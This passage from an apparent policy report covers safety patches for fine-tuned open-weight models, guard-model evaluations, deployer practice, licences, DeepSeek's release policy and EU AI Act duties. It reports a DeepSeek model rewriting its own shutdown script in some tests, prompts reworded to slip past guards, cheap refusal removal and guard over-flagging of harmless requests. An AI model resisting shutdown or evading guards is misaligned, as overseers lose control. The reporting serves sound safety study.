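The patches seemed to make the models' writing less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict, rose on all three models, most sharply on Llama-3-8B, from 8.0 to 14.4. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

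In the toxicity experiment, the same automatic scorer selected the training examples and graded the finished patch. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 did both. Training this way can teach a model to score well without becoming equally safe as judged by people. The paper also reports a second result for a toxicity prefix on Llama-2-7B, with the same kind of prompts and the same number of continuations, in which the failure rate was 43% instead of 12.5%. When the team trained that prefix further to reduce gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even with toxicity examples mixed in. A patch's performance evidently depends on the particular training run, and a later update that fixes one problem can partly undo the fix for another.

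### Guard models

How well a guard model works depends less on the main model's weights than on whether the text resembles the guard's training data.

Evaluations often report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best guards do well on familiar benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists an average F1 of 83.6 out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard when it judges model responses, with scores on individual benchmarks ranging from 70.5 to 92.1.

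In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 guards on less familiar material. They used AI models to extract rules from 17 regulatory documents and to write prompts that break those rules, in 13 language settings. Then they rewrote the prompts to sound like professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The same Qwen3Guard model caught 44% of the plain prompts and 4% of the rewritten ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of the plain prompts, 16% of the rewritten ones and 3% of harmful responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule along with each prompt, caught 94% of the plain prompts and 72% of the rewritten ones, but it also flagged 27% of the harmless plain prompts.

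These figures probably make the older guards look worse than they are. Some of the rules cover matters that no general list of harms includes, and a guard can hardly enforce a rule it wasn't given. Zhao and colleagues also built a competing guard, trained it on similar data and found that it did best. Still, deployers can learn little from a high score on standard benchmarks about how well a guard will enforce their own service's rules.

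*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guards in eight domains and also finds blind spots that vary by domain. In each of a dozen of its test sets, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught at most about 13% of the unsafe items.

False alarms are also common. *Exstill* (2026), from a vendor with its own guard to promote, compares guards on 72,229 items in six languages. gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models each wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless items. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which also introduces a competing product, reports a false-alarm rate of 16–17% for multilingual guards on Polish prompts.

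Rates like these matter more than they may seem, because most users of an ordinary service ask for nothing harmful. Suppose a website gets 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its guard catches nine of those but wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. The guard would block about 1,600 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones. A company in that position will be tempted to loosen the guard or turn it off.

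Most guards also work best in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guards in African languages, calls English results "a deceptive ceiling". In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma flagged only 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. But a multilingual exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English, with jailbreak protection the weakest. The exercise used human ratings wherever people and the AI judge disagreed.

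### What a deployer can infer from a published average

Suppose a deployer has its own fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B and knows only that SDA raised the mean by 2.3 points on eight others. It can reasonably expect the adapter to make its model refuse somewhat more harmful requests, and probably some more harmless ones. It can't infer the size of either effect or whether the model will be better overall, because the individual results ran from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 6.5. The eight models also weren't a random sample. Han and Takahashi picked them by hand, mostly from those with informative model cards.

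A short list of successes is even weaker evidence. In the hypothetical case, the research group reported that its adapter had worked on three sibling models. Seven of Han and Takahashi's 20 models declined overall, yet three models drawn at random from the 20 would all have avoided an overall decline about a quarter of the time. So three good results don't rule out a patch that often fails.

Deployers seem to have to measure a patch's effect to know whether it works on their model. Han and Takahashi found that neither the safety notes on model cards nor the similarity between a fine-tune's refusal direction and the original model's predicted which models would improve. Matching the training recipe might not help much either, because Cao and colleagues' results varied a lot with the random seed alone.

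The deployer also has to measure the harms that matter for the model's intended use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight patch combined with a shift in the activations raised it to 97.5%. On requests that would breach fair-lending rules, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero after fine-tuning, and the repair only returned it to 8.3%. After the repair, 83.3% of answers still gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion. Judging by the percentages, the test was probably very small, perhaps 24 prompts, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. The original model had hardly ever refused these requests, so restoring its behaviour could not have made the assistant safe for lending.

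The benefits company needed a similar test of its own. It would have had to ask its chatbot about late payments, missed meals and medicines, with and without the adapter, and have someone who knows the subject read the answers. It also needed to count how many ordinary benefits questions the patched model refused.

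## What do deployers do in practice?

The benefits company launched its chatbot without measuring the patch's effect on its own model. Hardly anyone has studied what companies do between downloading a model and releasing it to users, so it is hard to tell whether this is typical. Decent figures exist on how many developers use open-weight models and what fine-tuners disclose, but the evidence on safety work before release is limited to a handful of cases and some surveys by companies that sell security products.

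### How widely companies use open-weight models

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of open-model users ran them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. This suggests that about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has an interest in high adoption figures, though the lower production rate for open models does not serve that interest.

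Large companies seem to find it as hard as small companies do to put open models into production. For closed models, the production rate rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while for open models it stayed between 53% and 57%. Developers commonly had difficulty with deployment and scaling, maintenance and updates, and the cost of running the infrastructure, but they rarely complained about the models' performance. Safety patching adds to this work, because a company that runs its own copy of a model has to notice when the model needs a fix, then install and test the fix.

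Traffic figures also suggest substantial use. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites data from Vercel, whose gateway routes developers' requests to models from many providers. Open-weight models handled about 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. In June, roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had at least one such model in production. The data cover only one company's customers and probably miss firms that run models on their own machines. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use worldwide but only 4% of the revenue.

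Many of these models are Chinese, and many are modified. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. That count indicates how much fine-tuning goes on, but not how many of the derivatives reach customers.

### What surveys can and cannot establish about safety work

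Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that 15% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving generative AI in the previous year. The incidents mostly involved leaked data, biased outputs or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Lakera sells a guard product, so it benefits if companies think they are unprepared. The true rate could be higher, because companies that don't monitor their models have few incidents to report, or lower, because companies that have had trouble may be keener to answer a security survey.

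More than half of organisations building with AI have given AI agents access to their cloud systems without guardrails, according to Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026). Orca also sells security products. Agents are software that lets a model take actions, and "guardrails" for them can cover much more than a classifier that screens text. Neither vendor's figure separates open-weight models from hosted ones, so both are weak evidence about how deployers treat a downloaded fine-tune.

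A company might also rely on its users to catch a model's mistakes. Mozilla reports that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. That figure is the top of a range, but it suggests user approval is a poor substitute for testing.

There seem to be no representative figures on how many deployers of open-weight models use a guard model, test again after fine-tuning, monitor conversations or name someone responsible for the result. There is also no estimate of how often deployers test a patch on the exact model they ship. Han and Takahashi recommend this test before any high-stakes release, but they studied published models, not the companies that use them.

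### Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor

The most detailed recent account of what individual companies do comes from a political investigation by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Their report, published on 20 November 2026, covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so they are not a representative sample.

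Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Even if only one in 10,000 of the assistant's exchanges went badly wrong, that would be about eight a day.

DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which meant spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. The company therefore has some kind of approval step. A patch like SDA only works within one base family, so a company with 25 families could need 25 adapters, plus a separate test for every fine-tune. DoorDash also said that it could switch away from most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger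 system could take up to six months. A delay that long gives a company a strong reason to patch the model it already has.

Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a safety problem in Moonshot's model could not have known that it might affect Cursor.

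IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The benefits company is in the same position on a much smaller scale. As the chairmen point out, this makes spending figures a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

The companies evidently did some checking, because the committees reviewed internal evaluation records. The chairmen had also asked DoorDash for its risk assessments and its policies on approving, testing and monitoring models, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. They wanted to question staff responsible for infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement, and legal or compliance review. In a large company, the decision to use a model can therefore involve five or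 more departments, and it may be unclear which should be responsible for a missing test. IANS's coverage gives usage, costs and replacement times for the three companies but no test results. The internal evaluations could have covered accuracy, price or security without testing for harmful answers.

The committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But it doesn't affect whether the model gives a user dangerous advice. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as predicting that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money, which is too strong a claim for the three companies in the investigation.

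According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, the investigation focused mainly on the models' origins, data and training, on possible copying from American models, and on how companies acquire them, rather than on accidental damage to a model's refusals. In their foreword, the chairmen warn that companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into products without telling buyers where it came from, and that these products inherit the model's behaviour. Composer 2 illustrates their point about origin, which is a good one, but they are only partly right about behaviour, because fine-tuning can remove refusals that the original model had.

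People can also deliberately remove a model's refusals for little money. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. So a company that downloads a modified version of such a model can't assume that version still refuses what the original did.

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list that would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. This would have helped Cursor's customers. To be useful for safety patches, the list would also need to name each patch and its version, and ideally report the result of testing it on the finished model.

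### Companies that altered a model before offering it

Some companies change a Chinese model's behaviour and publish the result. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder, a model that writes software. Hirundo sells such alterations, so the account is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually specific about what the company tested.

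Hirundo asked the original model to build the same kinds of application for different customers. When the prompt named a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one, the model was 19% more likely to produce an application that could be hacked. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that one user could see the others' private data was 28% higher. Hirundo then tried the simplest available patch, an instruction in the prompt to write secure code. With that instruction, the US contractor's applications were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

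After Hirundo edited the weights, none of the three gaps remained, and the model built working applications on ten other coding tasks as often as before. This is better evidence than many patch authors offer, because it compares the model before and after the edit and checks for a side effect. But closing a gap between customers means only that they receive equally secure code, and all of it could be insecure. Tests of code security also don't measure how the edited model responds to a request for help with a crime. A deployer would have to test that separately, particularly because Hirundo describes its edit as removing part of the model's alignment.

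A second example is ReAligned, which Lazarus AI published after training the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to change its political answers. The model card mentions fewer refusals. A deployer might welcome that if the original refuses to discuss Chinese politics, but would want to know which other refusals had gone. ReAligned scored about the same overall as the original in Han and Takahashi's tests. That is reassuring for one model, though a model can keep its overall score while doing worse on particular harms.

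Hirundo and Lazarus AI altered models to correct something in the original, while Airbnb and Anysphere customised theirs for particular tasks. Neither kind of change is a safety patch for damage caused by fine-tuning. There appears to be no detailed public account of a named company applying such a patch to an unrelated developer's model and reporting the results from its own product.

### What model cards tell a deployer

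A deployer that can't test everything may look to the model card instead. Han and Takahashi's census, based on a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, gives a good idea of what these cards contain. It covers derivatives of two larger models as well as those of the small models mentioned earlier. For each card that passed the keyword filter, they used a language model to check whether the publisher had documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

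| Base models | Derivatives found | Cards kept | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models (1–2 billion parameters) | 2,688 | 1,298 | 82% | 82% | 28% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 81% | 90% | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 89% | 92% | 50% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the cards kept. Most fine-tuners explain what their model is for and how they trained it. Far fewer identify the data, and only about one in nine of those working with small models mention safety. About 5% of the small-model cards (65) document all four items.

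Even 11% is probably too high for small fine-tunes in general, because the keyword filter favoured cards that discuss training or safety. The cards it dropped are unlikely to contain many safety notes. If they contain none, the share among all 2,688 derivatives is about 5.5%. The screening was also rough, since Han and Takahashi used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three judges that often disagreed about refusals. The census also excludes fine-tunes that companies keep private.

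A safety note doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, so a deployer has to read what the note describes and then check it. Han and Takahashi recorded safety notes for five of the eight larger fine-tunes they tested. Three of those five came from publishers who had set out to weaken the model's refusals, and the fourth was ReAligned. Only the fifth, a content-safety model from NVIDIA, had a note about protective measures. They also recorded "Meta default safety" for the version of Llama-3.2-1B from before Meta's safety training, which complied with far more harmful requests than the finished model. They recorded no safety note for the official Qwen3-1.7B, even though they used it as a safety-trained reference.

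Base developers often disclose little too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters story on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have run tests privately, but a deployer who wants to know how much safety a fine-tune has lost needs a score for the original, and for most of these models it would have to test the original itself.

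### What hosting platforms leave to the customer

Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face gets the weights and whatever documentation the publisher chose to write, but no guard model to monitor conversations and no one to contact when an answer goes wrong. The census suggests that Hugging Face doesn't require a safety note, since nearly nine in ten of the small-model cards it retained lacked one. Hugging Face also hosts models whose publishers advertise that they have removed refusals. Han and Takahashi used several of these models in their study.

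Deployers also choose the system prompt. Han and Takahashi obtained all their results with one shared prompt, and they caution that these results don't estimate how each model behaves with its own default format. A company that attaches the same adapter to the same fine-tune but writes a prompt about housing benefit may see different refusal rates.

Cloud providers offer more help, but how much depends on what the customer buys. A provider that runs the model and sells access to it can screen requests and answers, either by default or only if the customer configures a filter. Customers who rent a bare machine and load their own fine-tune usually have to install a guard themselves. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers turn on the providers' filters, change the default settings or turn them off.

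Even a careful deployer can end up running a model without the safeguards it was tested with. Suppose engineers test a model through a provider's service with a filter running, find the results acceptable, and later move the same weights to their own servers to save money. They may see no reason to test it again because the model hasn't changed. But the earlier results were for the model and the provider's filter together, and the new setup doesn't include that filter.

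## What do licences and release documents say about safeguards?

Engineers who move a model from a provider's service to their own servers may lose the provider's filter, and the model's licence probably doesn't require them to replace it. Most open-weight licences allow almost any use of the weights and offer no guarantee of how the model will behave. Some ban harmful uses, but few require deployers to keep, add or update safeguards, and those requirements are narrow. Developers cover safeguards mainly in model cards, use guides and release policies, which usually don't bind deployers.

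### What the licences require

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 61.5% of the licensed models used an ordinary open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, both originally written for software. Another 12.1% used a responsible AI licence, or RAIL, which lets people use and modify a model but bans particular uses. McDuff and colleagues include the Llama and Gemma licences in this second group and list Alibaba's Qwen among the families without use restrictions.

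A developer's licence terms can differ from one model to the next. DeepSeek released its V2 and V3 models with a list of banned uses, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes MIT as the company's main licence now. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, then released the small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Two months later, it released a much larger model under a new "Muse Model License" with limited commercial terms, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

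| Licence | Warranty and liability | Banned uses | Duties about safeguards | What must pass to later recipients | How the licensor can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No warranty; no liability for any claim | None | None | Copyright notice and licence text | Copyright claim |
| Apache 2.0 | No warranty; no liability for damages unless the law requires it | None | None | Licence text, existing notices and a note on changed files | Copyright claim |
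| Llama 3.2 and 4 | No warranty; no liability for lost profits or indirect damage | Long list | Not to remove safety measures intentionally; to disclose known dangers to users | Licence, attribution notice and the name "Llama" | Ends the licence, after which the user must delete the model |
| Gemma (2025 terms) | No warranty; limited liability | Long list | Not to try to get around safety filters | Licence, with the use restrictions as binding terms | Restricts use or ends the licence |
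| DeepSeek's earlier licence | No warranty; no liability for damages | List | None | Use restrictions as binding terms | Restricts use, remotely if possible |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | No warranty; no liability for damages | List | To make reasonable efforts to use the latest version | Licence, with the use restrictions as binding terms | Restricts use, remotely if possible |

The Llama terms come closest to requiring fine-tuners to keep safeguards. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibits them from intentionally removing safety measures. Someone who strips out a model's refusals and advertises the result breaches this rule, but the fine-tuner in the hypothetical case would not, because they only trained the model on questions about public services and weakened its refusals by accident.

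The same policy sensibly requires deployers to tell users about known dangers, but a company that tests as little as the benefits company did knows of few to disclose.

CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence of the first Stable Diffusion image models, comes closest to requiring users to patch, since they must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This requirement is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. A new release of the original model doesn't update the versions other people have made from the old one, and a deployer that switched to the new release would lose its fine-tuning.

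Some licensors take more care to protect their names than to protect users. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.2 to begin that model's name with "Llama". Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to the MIT text, that very large commercial products display the model's name. This may be partly because outsiders can spot a missing name more easily than a missing safety test.

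Use restrictions are also hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues consider tools for checking whether people obey them "severely lacking". Scanning public code can reveal where a developer uses a model, but may not show whether the licence bans that use. McDuff and colleagues suggest model fingerprints, watermarks and channels for public complaints. The automated summary in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License* lists a right to restrict use remotely among DeepSeek's earlier terms, but such a right has little practical effect on a copy on the deployer's own machine. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Enforcement is up to the licensor, and a chatbot user harmed by a banned use generally can't sue for breach of a licence between two other parties.

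### What a disclaimer can do

The benefits company may have accepted three licences, one each for the base model, the fine-tune and the adapter. The research group that made the adapter licenses it to the company and uses the base model under a licence from the base developer. Because the group calculated the adapter from the base model's weights, some of the base licence's conditions may also apply to the adapter.

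Suppose all three licences are permissive. The company compensates the user who ended up in hospital, then tries to recover the money from the research group because the adapter didn't work. The disclaimer gives the group a strong defence, since the company took the adapter for free, with no promise that it would work. Apache 2.0 also makes recipients solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. The fine-tuner and the base developer can defend themselves in the same way.

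The Llama licence goes further by requiring the licensee to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims connected with its use of the model. If the user sued Meta and won, Meta could try to recover the money from the deployer. Between businesses, these terms tend to shift losses to the deployer, even when someone else made the mistake.

These terms cannot take away the user's own claim, because she never agreed to them. A court is unlikely to hold her to a document that nobody showed her, even though the Llama 4 policy treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it, and a visitor to the website arguably uses the model. Even terms that she had accepted on the company's own website might fail. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Some American bills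 would also void liability waivers for AI. To win, she still needs a legal basis for holding a stranger responsible, which is a separate question in each legal system.

A supplier can also promise more than a standard licence does. Apache 2.0 expressly allows someone who redistributes the work to sell support or a warranty, but only on their own responsibility. A deployer that wants a patch author to answer for a failure could therefore buy a tested patch with a written warranty.

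### How terms disappear downstream

Even the few duties in restrictive licences often disappear when people re-release a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licences through families of models on Hugging Face, which hosts about 2 million models. When a derivative's licence differed from its parent's, it tended to replace restrictive terms, such as those in the Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences, with more permissive ones. The paper suggests that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

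The losses appear even larger when models reach applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. They found a licence conflict in 35.5% of the 362,424 links they classified between a model and a project. When the model had a use-restricted AI licence, the project had that kind of licence in only 0.4% of links.

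That finding depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Commission to the same links, the conflict rate was 3.2%, because that table wasn't designed for AI-specific restrictions. They also looked for code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the project may not redistribute the model, and it is arguable whether it then has to repeat the model's terms. The studies are better evidence that developers give model licences little attention than that a third of these projects could lose a lawsuit.

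Permissive licences have a different problem, in that people often apply the label without including the text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Software projects further down the chain did much better, at 74.2%, but only 5.75% of applications preserved the notices of models that had supplied them properly.

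Jewitt and colleagues mainly worry that a licence label without the licence text may not give users valid permission. Leaving out the text could also weaken the publisher's protection, because the text contains the disclaimer. If the research group had written only "MIT" on its download page, the company could argue that it never accepted a disclaimer. A court might well decide that the label was enough, since anyone can look up the MIT licence, but a patch author who is relying on the disclaimer should probably include it in full.

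Some intermediaries do pass the terms on. In its *开源许可声明* (open-source licence notice), Tencent Cloud tells users of a service built on DeepSeek's models to follow DeepSeek's code and model licences. But restoring missing licences would improve safety only to a limited extent. A RAIL licence would show a deployer which uses the developer bans, while an MIT licence wouldn't mention safety. Neither would contain the test results that the benefits company needed.

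### Advice outside the licence

In April 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, held a workshop with GitHub on how to divide safety work for open models. The resulting guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, lists 15 measures and suggests who should take each one. It assigns the main responsibility for safety evaluations to the model's original provider, with a secondary role for those who adapt the model or build applications. It also recommends that providers publish guidance and tools for those downstream, citing Meta's Llama Guard as an example.

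The guidance distinguishes misuse from "reckless use", which results from misguided or uninformed actions. "Reckless use" fits the benefits company better. The guidance also says that providers can't ensure that anyone follows their advice. It describes model adapters as often overlooked and says they might need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

Developers now do several of the things on the list, though the workshop may not be the reason. Meta publishes its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* on a developer site that also offers a set of "Llama Protections" and a developer use guide. OpenAI warns in its model card for gpt-oss that developers and enterprises may need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections around its hosted models.

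A developer may rely on several layers of protection and release only one of them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a hosted model. Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached its "high risk" category before safeguards, and accepted the risk that remained after it added several layers of mitigation. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights are public. In its announcement of the open model, Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and encourages developers to tune the model further, but doesn't report how much of the safety training remains after tuning.

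### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approval for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights, so the company will test without them every model it plans to release openly.

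The week before, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately in each area:

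- **L1:** The model poses less risk than the strongest open-weight models DeepSeek uses for comparison. The company may release its weights.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds those open models but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, favour mitigations that still work after release, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.
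- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not release its weights unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin before any red line.

Testing without guardrails and favouring mitigations that survive release are the right priorities for open weights. But the tiers depend on comparisons with other models, so if competitors release more dangerous weights, a model that would have been L2 can become L1 without getting any safer. DeepSeek plans to record each release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which could reveal this problem if the committee takes it seriously. The committee has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's own management and teams. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

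DeepSeek promises deployers a model card with every release. According to 程, the card will list intended uses, known limitations, a summary of test results and the reasons for the release decision, and is meant to help deployers use the model safely in their own setting. DeepSeek will also watch for public reports of problems and accept feedback. The card's listed contents don't include a measure of how well refusals survive fine-tuning, and none of the four risk areas covers careless advice about heart tablets.

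程 reports that DeepSeek counts its licence and acceptable-use terms among its mitigations, and that they cover all the harms its policy identifies. But the MIT licence doesn't ban any uses, so any bans would have to come from separate terms, and it isn't obvious that someone who downloads the weights under MIT from a third-party site has agreed to them.

### Whether a warning transfers responsibility

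Unless the licence incorporates a developer's advice to add a guard model, a deployer can ignore it without breaching a contract. But a company that read OpenAI's warning and launched without a guard would find it harder to call a harmful answer unforeseeable, and most people would blame the company more.

Holding a deployer responsible doesn't necessarily make the developer less responsible. If a developer knows about a defect that it could have fixed cheaply before release, a warning in the model card is a poor substitute for the fix. Otherwise developers could avoid responsibility for any defect by disclosing it. The developer has a much stronger case for leaving a safeguard to the deployer when the safeguard depends on the particular product. For example, the developer of a base model couldn't have written a guard policy about late benefit payments and rationed medicine for a website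 it had never heard of.

A useful warning also has to be specific and reach the right people. A deployer told to "add appropriate safeguards" has to guess which ones. An engineer can act on a warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, if it comes with a test to run before and after. The benefits company had downloaded a stranger's fine-tune, so it would have seen the base developer's advice only if it had gone back to the original model's page.

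In this case, a general warning from the base developer would probably have changed little, because the company's engineers already knew about the problem. But they had no reason to doubt that the adapter worked on their model. The research group could have given them one by stating on the download page that it had tested the adapter on only three models and that users should measure its effect on their own models.

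## What does European law require of a deployer who patches a model?

The research group's licence did not require it to warn users that its adapter might fail on their models, and the European Union's AI Act probably wouldn't have either. For an ordinary chatbot, the Act doesn't require anyone to test a safety patch. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is much stricter on the company that offers the chatbot. That company may have to compensate an injured user even if it was careful and the fault was in a component it had downloaded for free.

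### Provider or deployer

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers" and fewer on "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this year's amendments kept both definitions. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it under its own brand is therefore usually a provider, and often also a deployer because it runs the system.

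The Act treats an AI system separately from the general-purpose model inside it. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a case similar to the benefits company's, in which a business modestly fine-tunes such a model and builds it into a customer-facing chatbot under its own brand. The business is the provider of the chatbot, while the original developer remains the provider of the model.

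A model's provider has to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires the model to refuse any request. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A safety patch can't take a model out of the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject existing or planned mitigations as grounds for an exemption.

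The guidelines also treat a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU when the base developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution or use. The company would then have to publish a summary of the model's training data, even though it has probably never seen that data.

### When a modifier becomes the model's provider

Someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's main indicator is training compute, the number of operations used in training. A modifier who uses more than a third of the original model's training compute probably becomes the provider of the new version.

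Base developers don't always publish that figure. A modifier who can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it uses a fallback. The fallback is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

These thresholds are very high. The Commission approximates the training compute of a large language model as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a fine-tuner updates all the weights, P stays the same, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as many tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. A fine-tuner would have to train it on about 12 trillion tokens to become its provider.

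The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". A modifier who meets it has to document only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the full set of heavier duties applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

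### How much compute a patch needs

Suppose a patch author wants to find a safety direction, as in the Safety Direction Adapter, for a model with 27 billion parameters. The author runs 6,000 prompts of 200 tokens each through the model, which makes 1.2 million tokens. Running a model forwards, without training it, takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is

2 × (27 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations.

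The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² is about 500,000 times higher.

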